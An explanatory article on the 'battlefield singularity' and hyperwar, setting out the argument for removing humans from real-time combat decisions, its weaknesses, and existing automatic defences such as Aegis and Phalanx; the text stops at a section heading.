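# The "singularity on the battlefield" and the case for removing humans from real-time combat decisions

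## What is the "singularity on the battlefield", and where did the idea come from?

The "singularity on the battlefield", or battlefield singularity, is a supposed future point at which combat moves too fast for humans to take part in its individual decisions. An officer could no longer approve or reject each proposed attack, because machines would find, choose and strike targets in less time than a person needs to understand the situation. A force that waited for human approval would lose to one that did not. The phrase entered military debate through Chinese writing from 2016. American authors call much the same prospect "hyperwar". Both are forecasts, and specialists disagree about how much of war could ever work this way.

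The name recalls the "technological singularity", the conjectured moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves and soon surpass people at everything. The military idea requires only machines that are faster than people at particular combat tasks, such as tracking a missile or matching guns to targets. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, the report that brought the Chinese phrase to English readers, uses "AI" to mean narrow systems, which handle one kind of task. Stock-trading programs are a civilian parallel, since they are also narrow systems and they buy and sell within milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. Some military authors merge the two ideas. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an essay from Marine Corps University, imagines machines pushing human decision-makers aside and supposes that these would probably be general AI, able to match or exceed people in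 every kind of thinking. That assumption is much stronger than the argument about combat speed requires.

### The basic terms

Most writing on the subject starts from the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, a model of decision-making by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. A fighter pilot notices a glint to his right (observe), recognises an enemy aircraft turning towards him (orient), chooses to climb (decide) and pulls back the stick (act). By then the enemy has moved, and the cycle starts again. The pilot who completes it faster keeps changing the situation before his opponent has finished reacting to the last change. Chinese authors know the model well. Jia and Wang (2020), two civilian scholars in Beijing, count a faster "Boyd cycle" among the main military effects of AI in their study of AI and the form of war, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*.

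The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* shortens this to detecting, targeting and striking threats. Suppose a drone films a howitzer under some trees. An analyst confirms what it is, a headquarters assigns an artillery battery, the battery fires, and the drone flies over again to check whether the howitzer still works. Unlike Boyd's loop, which describes how one side decides, the kill chain describes the practical work, which several people and units may share. A machine can therefore speed up one step, such as recognising the howitzer in the video, without speeding up the others.

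Three other terms describe how much control people have over a weapon as it operates. For example, suppose a warship has guns that defend it against missiles. With a human in the loop, the computer tracks an incoming missile and recommends firing, but the gun doesn't fire until an officer approves that shot. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the gun fires by itself and nobody can intervene during the action.

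Navies have long had equipment of this kind. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described it in an October 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Automated air and missile defences date from at least the 1980s. The crew of a US Navy warship can switch on a mode in which the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself.

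Such a mode is useful because incoming missiles can leave too little time for an officer to approve each shot. For illustration, a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 15 kilometres away reaches the ship in 50 seconds. One officer can probably approve one shot in that time. If ten missiles arrive together and he must deal with them in turn, he has five seconds for each. The battlefield singularity is the same shortage of time, extended from a ship's last line of defence to combat in general.

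The last distinction is between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might send a drone to a stretch of road to destroy any tank it finds there. A decision-support system proposes targets or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. It might analyze video of the same road, mark six suspected tanks and leave the choice to an officer. The officer still makes each decision, but he may have to make more per hour than he can think about, so the question of speed arises for both kinds of system.

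### An American forecast from 2001

People expected war to outgrow its human participants before today's AI existed. In "Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking", a 2001 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Thomas K. Adams argued that warfare had begun to leave "human space", a phrase he borrowed from the writer Robert J. Bunker for the battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses. Radar let crews fire at enemies they saw only as green images on a screen. Cruise missiles then took over missions that had needed a pilot, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun could search for a target, track it and engage it on its own.

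Adams could also point to the US Senate Armed Services Committee, which in 2000 added $246.3 million to its version of the next year's defence bill to speed up work on unmanned combat systems. The committee wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen.

Both deadlines passed with the goals far from met. *Parameters* reprinted the article in 2011, after the aircraft deadline had passed. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, was sceptical because analysts had been predicting since the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat, and they had exaggerated. This history is a good reason to distrust timetables, but it is weaker evidence against the direction of Adams's argument, because taking the crew out of a vehicle doesn't necessarily take people out of the decisions. A pilot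 who flies a drone from a ground station is no longer on the battlefield but still decides when to fire.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. According to Kania, the match seemed to capture the imagination of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), at the highest levels, and it led to a series of seminars. She judged that it had shaped the PLA's thinking about military AI more deeply than any war had. By early April, *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had published a summary of a workshop on the match and its implications for command decisions.

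Go mattered to Chinese strategists because they saw it as a model of military command. One commentary that Kania quotes compares the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning his strategy. They reasoned that if a program could out-plan the best player alive, one might someday out-plan a general.

The inference from Go to combat has gaps. Go players see the whole board, follow fixed rules and take turns, while a commander works from partial and often false reports against an enemy who does not wait. AlphaGo was strong evidence that machines could plan well in a game with complete information, but it was no evidence about combat speed, since Lee lost despite having ample time to think. Kania found a "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in PLA writings, but also warnings that AI was not all-powerful and that the army should tie its use to real military needs.

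The interest in speed also had American roots. PLA researchers followed the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, a 2010s programme to preserve the American military lead through AI and robotics. In several articles they also analysed Deep Green, a decision-support project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from the mid-2000s. It aimed to generate possible courses of action for a commander, evaluate them and predict their effects, so that the enemy would always be responding to American moves. A Chinese defence-industry expert whom Kania cites went on to describe "OODA 2.0", in which machines gather and analyse information, and a coming "OODA 3.0" that AI would make possible.

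On 18 March 2016, three days after the last game in Seoul, the website China Military Online published an article by Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, titled in translation "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". Kania cites it when she introduces the battlefield "singularity" (奇点, *qidian*). The account below relies on her English summary, not on Chen's Chinese text, and she refers to "certain PLA thinkers" without separating Chen's views from those of others.

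In Kania's account, armed forces adopt AI and join people and machines more closely so that they can decide faster and seize the initiative. Operations speed up until the human mind can no longer keep up and commanders can no longer stay directly "in the loop". They move "on the loop", where they keep ultimate authority but don't take part in each combat decision. Intelligent machines then become the main fighters, while people serve as planners, administrators and commanders.

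### Hyperwar

American authors were developing a similar idea. In July 2017, John R. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They used "hyperwar", a word that already had other meanings, for conflict that machines wage with the help of AI. They considered the shift to hyperwar comparable in importance to the arrival of cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg.

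In an interview a few weeks later, C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said that hyperwar uses machine autonomy "to shrink the OODA cycle to nothingness", making it almost impossible in most places to keep people in the loop. He also expected rich countries such as the United States to lose much of their long-held advantage from expensive training once poorer enemies could field software "pilots" that never tire and practise in simulation.

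Husain still expected people to decide whether to start a war and commanders to supply the intent behind operations. He thought a person might even be needed to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, especially in peacetime or in small conflicts. In his view, victory would depend partly on finding the right balance, because too little human control too soon would endanger safety and too much would expose a force to a faster enemy. Husain knew the technology, but his own company sold products in this market, and in the C4ISRNET interview he gave no measurements of how quickly people or machines complete any of these tasks, so his claims are best read as a hypothesis.

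The meaning of "hyperwar" has also drifted. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (2018), Allen and Husain called it a form of warfare that would unfold "at speeds we cannot fully anticipate". In a December 2021 talk to a Pentagon audience, summarised by NSI (2021), Allen defined it as the acceleration of conflict through advanced technologies, a definition broad enough to include wars sped up by the telegraph and the railway. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), an announcement of the same talk, gives a narrower definition, in which automation eventually minimises human control over most decisions. The narrower sense took hold among military writers. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, for instance, describes a hyperwar as a conflict in which human decisions may be almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. Hyperwar in this sense is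 close to warfare after the battlefield singularity.

### What Kania reported, and what she did not

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, released Elsa Kania's report on 28 November 2017. The report gave the Chinese idea its English name and most of its fame. Kania wrote that the PLA appeared to have no formal strategy for AI, that technical officers and commanders probably held different views, and that the force did not yet have a coherent set of ideas about AI in warfare. Later authors have sometimes been less careful, treating the singularity as a belief of the PLA as a whole.

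Kania recorded a range of opinion on the most sensitive point, whether humans should stay involved in combat decisions. Some writers would keep commanders on the loop, but some PLA thinkers openly discussed taking people out of it, which set them apart from the official American position. Kania thought consensus on this was unlikely and did not expect the PLA to move soon towards full autonomy.

Her reasons came from the organisation's habits. The PLA concentrates authority at the top, and its senior commanders sometimes bypass several ranks to direct a small unit, a practice called "skip-echelon command". Leaders who distrust their subordinates might welcome a machine that reduces their need for them. But they might also refuse to let software make decisions they wouldn't leave to a colonel. The PLA also serves the Communist Party rather than the state, so any system that seemed to weaken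 the Party's control would meet resistance.

Other studies of Chinese military writing support this caution. Hsieh (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, judged that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and experimenting. Hsieh cites a Chinese article, published on a Communist Party news site the day after Kania's report, with a title to the effect that military AI must give prominence to the role of people. Iida (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a study from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, found that participants in the PLA debate expected joint decision-making by AI and human commanders to become the norm, with each making up for the other's weaknesses. They also expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting, while people moved to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns.

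In that account, people are farther from combat, but the change does not amount to a singularity. Jia and Wang, who are more cautious still, treat current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They expect it to make existing forces more effective without upsetting the nuclear balance between the great powers.

The singularity is part of a broader Chinese discussion of "intelligentised" warfare (智能化), in which AI becomes as central to military power as information technology is now. Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, attributes this broader belief to Chinese military leaders. A general who expects AI to become that important could still want an officer to approve every strike. Chinese writings also reveal little about Chinese equipment. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders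 cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has brought AI into its forces, although the PLA has made the technology a priority.

### Scharre's version

Scharre wrote the preface to Kania's report and helped edit it, and he has since done much to keep the term in use. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he credited "some Chinese scholars" with the phrase and described a tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond, so that they have to be "completely out of the loop". He started from the automatic defences on warships, which he called a very narrow domain of machine control, and imagined that domain growing until it covered an entire front. In this scenario, swarms of thousands of drones on each side would react to one another while other systems found moving targets and fired missiles at them.

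Scharre compared people's role in this war to that of a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance or add new limits but cannot intervene in real time. He warned that if people no longer control the violence, it becomes unclear how they would contain or end it. He also raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which opposing machines escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them.

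This claim may be closer than it sounds to the one in Kania's summary, where commanders stay on the loop with final authority. Neither Kania's commander nor Scharre's coach takes part in individual combat decisions. The difference depends on whether the person can halt a particular attack once it is under way. Someone who can is on the loop, while someone who can only issue new instructions for the next hour's fighting is out of it during the action, whatever authority he holds on paper. Kania does not say which of these "ultimate decision-making authority" would mean in practice. The distinction matters because a general who can set the aims of a battle but cannot call off a mistaken strike has lost most of his control over who dies.

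Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the change might take several decades, noting that most of the drones then flying in Ukraine were remotely controlled and did not really work together. His estimate was a judgement rather than a calculation, and it concerned large-scale war along a whole front. He thought that people already could not be in the loop during the few seconds in which a ship defends itself against a salvo of missiles.

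## How does the argument for removing humans from real-time decisions run?

The case for taking people out of real-time combat decisions is a chain of separate claims. Its supporters rarely set out every one, and they don't all accept the same ones. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. In a fight, the side that decides and acts faster usually wins.
2. AI can shorten every step of the decision cycle except a person's judgement.
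3. As the other steps shrink, the person becomes the slowest step.
4. A rival will take the person out of that step and fight at machine speed.
5. A person who supervises the machines, without approving each attack, still keeps enough control.
6. Armed forces should therefore move people from approving attacks to supervising the machines that carry them out.

Husain, who co-wrote "On Hyperwar", makes the broadest version of the argument in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, a 2021 article in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University. Husain wants the American armed forces to go "all-in" on systems that run on AI, from single aircraft up to strategy. A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security news site, makes a much narrower claim. It rejects any "blanket case for autonomy" and covers only "a specific class of decisions", those in which the difference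 in speed between attack and defence is starting to decide the outcome. People would still handle planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel. The narrow version is easier to defend because the premises need to hold only in some kinds of combat.

### Speed as an advantage

The first premise is Boyd's idea of the OODA loop, applied to machines. Husain argues that with AI in every part of the loop, a small drone force could "always" outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional force at the points that matter, and an enemy with a slower loop could not respond. Senior American officials have made similar claims. General John Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command, told Warrior Maven in *Gen. Murray, Commanding General of Army Futures Command* that the most valuable military use of AI was to see, decide and act before the enemy does. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air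 Force, told a defence forum in December 2023 that "the critical parameter on the battlefield is time", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*.

The word "usually" matters in the premise because a battery that fires at a decoy within ten seconds gains nothing over one that takes two minutes and finds the real howitzer. Husain's "always" goes beyond his examples. He points to the Turkish TB2 drones that destroyed Armenian armour and air defences in 2020, but he describes pilots flying them from hundreds of miles away. He also says a TB2 costs about $2 million and can fly for 24 hours, while an American attack helicopter costs $100 million or more and can fly for two and a half. Price and endurance are good reasons to buy drones, but neither advantage depends on making decisions faster.

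To support the second premise, Husain divides combat into perception, decision and action, and claims machines already excel at all three. His evidence on perception is mostly civilian, such as software that outperformed Stanford radiologists at reading chest X-rays. On action, he cites AlphaDogfight, a simulated contest that DARPA held in 2020, in which an AI program easily beat a human F-16 pilot. He acknowledges that people have questioned whether the contest's rules were fair. He also reports that his own company's software beat people at judging when to abort a take-off, though he gives no figures.

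Husain's account of decision is the most original part of his argument. Military planners already use "correlation of forces" calculators, which estimate the outcome of a clash by comparing the strength of the two sides. Husain imagines dividing the battlefield into a grid of cells, each covering a small area and a short period. Software would identify the forces in each cell, calculate their balance, and search for the plan that does the most damage with the least movement and loss. It could practise by playing against itself millions of times. No commander could follow thousands of these calculations as they changed, let alone act on them.

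This claim is more about volume than reaction time, and it is plausible as far as it goes. But the calculation's accuracy depends on the strengths that planners assign to each unit. Calculating faster doesn't correct errors in those strengths, such as when a battalion that has lost the will to fight looks the same in the grid as one that hasn't.

Husain expects machines to take over the deciding as well as the sensing. The Cipher Brief essay considers what happens if people keep making the decisions. It argues that AI can compress the observing and orienting steps almost to nothing but cannot speed up a person's thinking, so the whole cycle can never run faster than that person. According to the essay, human judgement is worth the delay for most decisions, but the delay becomes a problem when an enemy refuses to accept a similar one.

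### How much time would removing the person save?

Simple arithmetic shows when the person becomes the slowest step. Suppose that, with a hypothetical weapon, sensing a target takes 60 seconds, processing the data 120, deciding 60 and acting 60.

| Who does what | Sensing | Processing | Deciding | Acting | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 60 s | 120 s | 60 s | 60 s | 300 s |
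| AI senses and processes, a person decides | 2 s | 2 s | 60 s | 60 s | 124 s |
| AI also decides | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s | 60 s | 65 s |
| Fast action, a person decides | 2 s | 2 s | 60 s | 1 s | 65 s |
| Fast action, AI decides | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s | 1 s | 6 s |

At first the officer's decision takes a fifth of the cycle, so replacing only him would save little time. Once AI has cut sensing and processing to two seconds each, his decision takes 48% of the cycle, though he is no slower than before. This illustrates the third premise. Replacing him with a machine that decides in one second then cuts the cycle from 124 seconds to 65, which makes the force 1.9 times as fast.

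That is an advantage, but the earlier change, which cut the cycle from 300 seconds to 124, was larger. It made the cycle 2.4 times as fast, and the officer still approved every attack. The US Army saw a similar gain in its Project Convergence exercise in 2020. According to Breaking Defense (2021), AI found possible targets in satellite images and passed the data to artillery in "tens of seconds", compared with "tens of minutes" for the traditional process. A person still approved each order before it went to the guns.

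The last two rows show cyber operations, where acting may mean sending a command over a network, which takes a second or less. The cycle takes 65 seconds when a person decides, nearly all of which is the time the person takes, and six seconds when a machine decides. Replacing the person with a machine makes this force about 11 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times for the first force.

Computer engineers know the rule behind this as Amdahl's law. If deciding takes a share *p* of the cycle, and a machine decides *k* times as fast as a person, then

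gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

In the first case *p* is 0.48 and *k* is 60, which gives a gain of 1.9. Even an instant decision could not raise the gain above 1.94, because the shell or drone still needs 60 seconds to reach the target. The gain from faster decisions therefore depends on how fast the other steps are. This calculation supports starting with cyber defence, as The Cipher Brief essay does when it warns that a human review of each software fix may be "the step that ensures we lose". The calculation gives less support for extending the conclusion to artillery or tanks.

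The same arithmetic can be used to judge compromises. In 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. The group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* concedes that the rule could give an advantage to an enemy without one. In the artillery example, a five-second decision lengthens the cycle from 65 seconds to 69, which few commanders would notice. When acting takes only one second, it lengthens the cycle from six seconds to ten, a serious handicap. The arithmetic doesn't show whether five seconds is enough time for a person to think.

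### More targets than one person can approve

The person can also become a bottleneck when there are too many decisions, even if each one is quick. In another illustrative case, a ship detects 12 missiles 25 kilometres away. They fly at 300 metres a second, so they arrive in 83 seconds. If an officer approves the interceptions one at a time and needs ten seconds for each, he needs 120 seconds for all 12. He can approve eight before the missiles arrive, but fewer in time to stop them, because the interceptors also need time to fly.

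In 2021, General Murray gave the larger example of a swarm of 100 drones. AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* reports that he asked whether a person could sort through the swarm and make "100 individual engagement decisions". Small drones might fly at about 30 metres a second. If they were first seen three kilometres away, the defenders would have about 100 seconds, or one second for each drone. Murray limited his point to "nuanced cases" in which people can't keep up, according to Inside Defense.

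Removing the person is only one way to clear the queue in time. Two officers who divided the 12 missiles between them would finish in 60 seconds. A radar that detected the missiles at 36 kilometres would give one officer the 120 seconds he needs. He could also give a single order to shoot down everything in the raid and let the ship choose the sequence. That would be a real decision, and probably a sound one, since nobody is aboard a missile and its course shows where it is going. But he would no longer approve each shot, so he would have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

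Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think that people under this kind of pressure will hand decisions to software without admitting it. In a 2024 essay, they compare them to Lucille Ball at a chocolate factory in *I Love Lucy*, hiding sweets in her hat because the conveyor belt runs too fast for her to wrap them. They expect officers who fall behind to approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without checking, or change the software's settings so that fewer decisions reach them, while the chain of command goes on believing that a human is in the loop. A headquarters could easily fall behind. If software proposes six targets a minute and an officer needs a minute to examine each, 300 unexamined targets will have piled up after an hour.

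Missile defence is the strongest case for the third premise, but it is unusual. The military historian Lawrence Freedman makes this point in his foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025). The problem is narrow, information is plentiful, and only a machine can calculate the missile's path and pick an interceptor in time. Many other military problems involve choosing priorities with scarce resources and unreliable communications. Americans for Responsible Innovation also accept the missile case, and exempt defences against incoming munitions from their five-second rule. The dispute is therefore about how many other kinds of combat resemble missile defence.

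### The rival

The first three premises show only that removing the person would bring an advantage. An army could decline it, as armies decline other advantages they consider too dangerous or dishonourable. The fourth premise makes the advantage seem necessary, because a force that needs 124 seconds per cycle would face one that needs 65 and completes almost two cycles in the same time.

The evidence for this is weaker than some speakers suggest. The Cipher Brief says only that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling". Murray went further, according to One News Page's *Artificial intelligence and war without humans*, and claimed that the ethical debate was not taking place in Russia, China or anywhere else. But Kania had already recorded disagreement among Chinese military writers in 2017 over whether people should stay involved in combat decisions. Husain lists new drones from Russia,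 Turkey, Iran, China and other countries, which proves that drones have spread but not that these countries are removing people from combat decisions, since each drone could still have a human pilot.

A planner might answer that he can't wait for proof, because if the enemy removes humans from real-time decisions on the first day of a war, it will be too late to start writing software. This is a reasonable argument for developing an automatic mode and practising with it, but a weaker one for using it before the enemy does, since a ship's crew can leave automatic defences switched off until an attack begins.

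### What the supervisor would control

The conclusion keeps people on the loop as supervisors, which makes it sound moderate, but the argument for speed threatens that role. Supervisors who can never risk intervening are, in practice, out of the loop. Kendall said in 2023 that "if the human is in the loop, you will lose", and that although people could watch over the AI, "if you try to intervene you are going to lose".

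A defender of supervision can reasonably reply that the supervisor need not step in often. He can let a hundred attacks go ahead and stop the one that looks wrong, which barely reduces the average speed. In the artillery-like example above, the weapon takes 60 seconds to act. If it is a drone that an operator can call off in flight, he can use that minute to check the target without delaying the attack.

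Human supervision fails when the weapon acts in one second, because the damage is done before the supervisor has read the screen. But removing the person made the force 11 times as fast in that case, compared with 1.9 times when the weapon was slower. Supervision is therefore least credible where automation gains the most speed, and none of the argument's premises resolves this conflict.

Some writers therefore define control differently. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, sets out a scale of autonomy in which human authority in the more autonomous systems lies "upstream", in their design and in the decision to authorise them. Commanders might set the area, the hours and the types of target before the machine goes out. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the Pentagon, expected most autonomous combat systems to work under a field commander's instructions.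 It also wanted people to be able to predict what a system would do, correct it in time, and afterwards examine a record of its reasoning. Kendall wanted to find ways to hold people accountable for what the AI does, because "You don't enforce laws against machines". Limits set beforehand and punishment afterwards are valuable, but neither stops a mistaken attack that is under way.

Criticisms of human approval strengthen the case for changing it, but not always for removing humans from real-time decisions. A person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure", according to C4ISRNET's *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026). Nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and skills fade without use. If that is right, abandoning approval loses little. But a supervisor has even less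 to do than someone who must approve each attack, so the same reasoning also counts against supervision. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) also argues that the present form of oversight can't work at machine speed, but calls for allied governments to redesign it and agree now on which judgements people should keep.

### Would the machine decide as well as the person?

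A faster decision is worth having only if it is nearly as good as the slower one, or if the delay would be fatal anyway, and the six steps leave out this condition. Husain treats it as inevitable that machines will decide better as well as faster.

In July 2026 Kendall, by then out of office, said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", provided one is confident that it is better. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that he based this partly on a flight in an F-16 controlled by AI. He judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. When the jet reached its minimum altitude of 10,000 feet during the manoeuvres, the AI pulled up and then resumed the fight. He could also easily imagine AI becoming perfect at deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets on a rifle range, a decision soldiers have to make there.

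Both examples have clear rules. The altitude limit is a number, and the people who run a range know in advance which targets are hostile. The examples give little evidence that a machine could tell whether a man carrying a long object across a field is a soldier. Still, Kendall's argument is important because it doesn't depend on speed. If machines did wrongly kill fewer people than humans do, there would be a case for using them even when an officer had an hour to think.

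### Reasons that do not depend on speed

Armed forces also want autonomy for practical reasons that do not depend on combat getting faster. The Defense Science Board listed rapid decision-making as one of six problems that autonomy could ease. The others included intermittent communications, large volumes of data and dangerous missions. Three of these reasons often appear alongside the argument from speed, and evidence for them is easy to mistake for evidence of a coming singularity.

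**Jammed communications.** A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and if an enemy jams it, the pilot loses control. The drone can then crash, turn back or finish the attack by itself. An army that wants it to finish the attack needs an autonomous weapon. This is true even if the target is a parked truck and the pilot has hours to decide, because his decision can't reach the drone. Jamming justifies less autonomy than speed does, since the pilot can take over again once the link returns. It also doesn't always favor more machinery. Freedman, writing about Ukraine, concluded that soldiers may have to fall back on older equipment and skills when their machines stop working.

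**An army may have too few operators for its drones.** Suppose a brigade has 300 drones and 30 trained pilots. If each drone needs a pilot's full attention, 270 stay on the ground, but if the drones can fly and search by themselves, the same 30 people can oversee all 300. The software pilots that Husain expects would help most with this shortage, along with cheap weapons that keep working without a skilled operator. An army with enough pilots would not have this problem.

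Machines can spare operators from danger by going where a commander would not send a crew. That benefit alone justifies only remote control, which leaves the decisions with people. In 2016 the Defense Science Board counted more than 11,000 American military drones, but people still remotely controlled the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and unmanned vehicles. General James Rainey, who later led Murray's former command, wrote in the same volume as Freedman that the army should "offload risk and work to machines". He wanted to free people for other tasks, including deciding when to use lethal force.

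Danger becomes an argument for autonomy when it combines with one of the other problems, as it does in clearing sea mines. The board described a method in which one undersea robot searched for mines by itself, while a crewed ship had to enter the minefield to control a second robot that disposed of them. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so keeping the crew well away from the mines means giving the second robot more independence. This case for autonomy doesn't depend on split-second decisions, because a moored mine can stay in place for years.

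Adopting autonomous weapons for these reasons doesn't show that combat has become too fast for human thought. An army might field drones that choose their own targets because the enemy jams its radios, and someone who rejects every premise about speed might still support that decision. Better radio links or more pilots would weaken the case for such drones, but neither would help an officer who has 83 seconds to stop 12 missiles.

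### Facts, forecasts and values

The first three premises are empirical. Researchers can time each step of a kill chain, with and without AI, and check whether the faster side wins in exercises and wars. The answers will probably differ between missile defence, artillery and cyber operations. The missing premise about the quality of machine decisions is also mainly empirical, although people must first agree on which mistakes are worst.

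The claim that a rival will remove humans from real-time decisions is a strategic one. It predicts the rival's choice, which may depend on what it expects everyone else to do. Equipment tests can show that the rival is able to remove them, but not that it will.

The claim that supervision keeps enough control is partly factual and partly moral. An experiment can measure how often a supervisor notices a mistaken attack in time to stop it, but whether catching nine in ten is enough when the tenth kills a family is a moral judgment. The conclusion that armed forces *should* make the change is moral as well as strategic, because it depends on weighing the danger of defeat against the wrong of killing without a human decision. Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, warn opponents of military AI not to confuse "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". Supporters can make the reverse mistake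 of treating proof that a machine can make the decision as proof that it should.

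## Which combat decisions do machines already make?

Machines already choose targets and fire at them in a few kinds of combat, mostly defences against missiles, rockets and shells that arrive within seconds. Elsewhere, a person usually still picks the target, and a machine does part of the work of hitting it. Participants in public debate often overlook how old the automatic defences are. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) criticises politicians and lawyers for treating autonomy in lethal weapons as a thing of the future.

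### Aegis, from the captain's rules to the launch

Aegis is the combat system that connects a US Navy warship's radar to its weapons. The Navy first fielded it in 1983, and its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. In *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Scharre describes visiting the school in Dahlgren, Virginia, where Aegis crews train. Its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had his sailors run a series of simulated shots for Scharre.

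The work starts months before a ship sails. Officers and senior sailors write rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine", for what the computer may do against each kind of threat, and the captain approves them. The rules draw on four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the objects that the radar has found | Prepares the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decides and fires |
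| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Must still act before anything fires |
| Auto-Special | Selects the target and fires | Watches, and can stop it |

A captain can set different rules for different threats, for example by requiring a person's approval to fire at aircraft but not at cruise missiles, which give less warning. When the ship reaches its station, the crew tests the rules to make sure nothing in the area would set off a launch in peacetime. A physical key makes the test safe. While the key's light is red, no current can reach the weapons, whatever command the computer sends.

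Only the captain may activate the rules, unless he gives that authority to the officer on watch in written orders. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no rules active, because the crew could turn them on in seconds.

Once Auto-Special is on and the key is green, the computer compares each object on the radar with the rules and launches a missile at any that match. The officer can block further launches by turning the key back to red, and the crew can press a button to destroy a missile already in flight. In the demonstration, the officer kept his hand on the key and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched.

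Scharre timed the shots with his watch. The manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special needed only "a handful of heartbeats". Against one missile, full automation saved less than a minute. Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two threats. He wanted the automatic mode for when cruise missiles come in from several directions while the ten or twelve people on watch are also directing fighters, shooting at patrol boats and launching a helicopter, because they could then miss a missile.

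The sailors faced one simulated target at a time, with a visitor watching. The demonstration is good evidence of the procedure, but weak evidence of how well a crew would supervise the system in an attack with many targets at once.

### Phalanx, the last few seconds

The Phalanx gun fires at missiles that have got past all other defenses. Its sea trials took place in 1977 and production began in 1978, according to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) writes that engineers created such weapons for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

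The gun has its own radar, and in automatic mode its program runs three checks on whatever the radar picks up. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists them:

- Is the object getting closer?
- Will it hit the ship if it stays on its present path?
- Is its speed between a set minimum and a set maximum?

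The crew can adjust the speed limits. If the object passes all three checks, the gun opens fire, and the program determines on its own when the target is destroyed and the firing should stop.

None of these checks shows who sent the object. Close-in guns seldom carry the radio equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, so Phalanx could in principle shoot at a friendly jet that flew straight at the ship at the right speed. The program selects targets by how they move, which works because hardly anything harmless flies straight at a ship at that speed.

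On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down an anti-ship missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM's announcement, *Houthis fire anti-ship cruise missile toward Red Sea* (2024), does not name the weapon the ship used. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a senior defence official confirmed it was the Phalanx gun and that the missile had come within a nautical mile. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers that distance in about six seconds. The crew very probably had the gun in automatic mode, but neither account confirms it.

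The Phalanx interception was also an exception. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* counted at least 68 drones and 19 missiles that American destroyers and aircraft had shot down since October 2023, and this was the first reported use of Phalanx among them. Officials said that destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles eight miles or more from the ship. It is much more common for armed forces to own weapons that can fire by themselves than to use them that way. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that such automatic modes have not been used widely in war.

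### Missile defence on land

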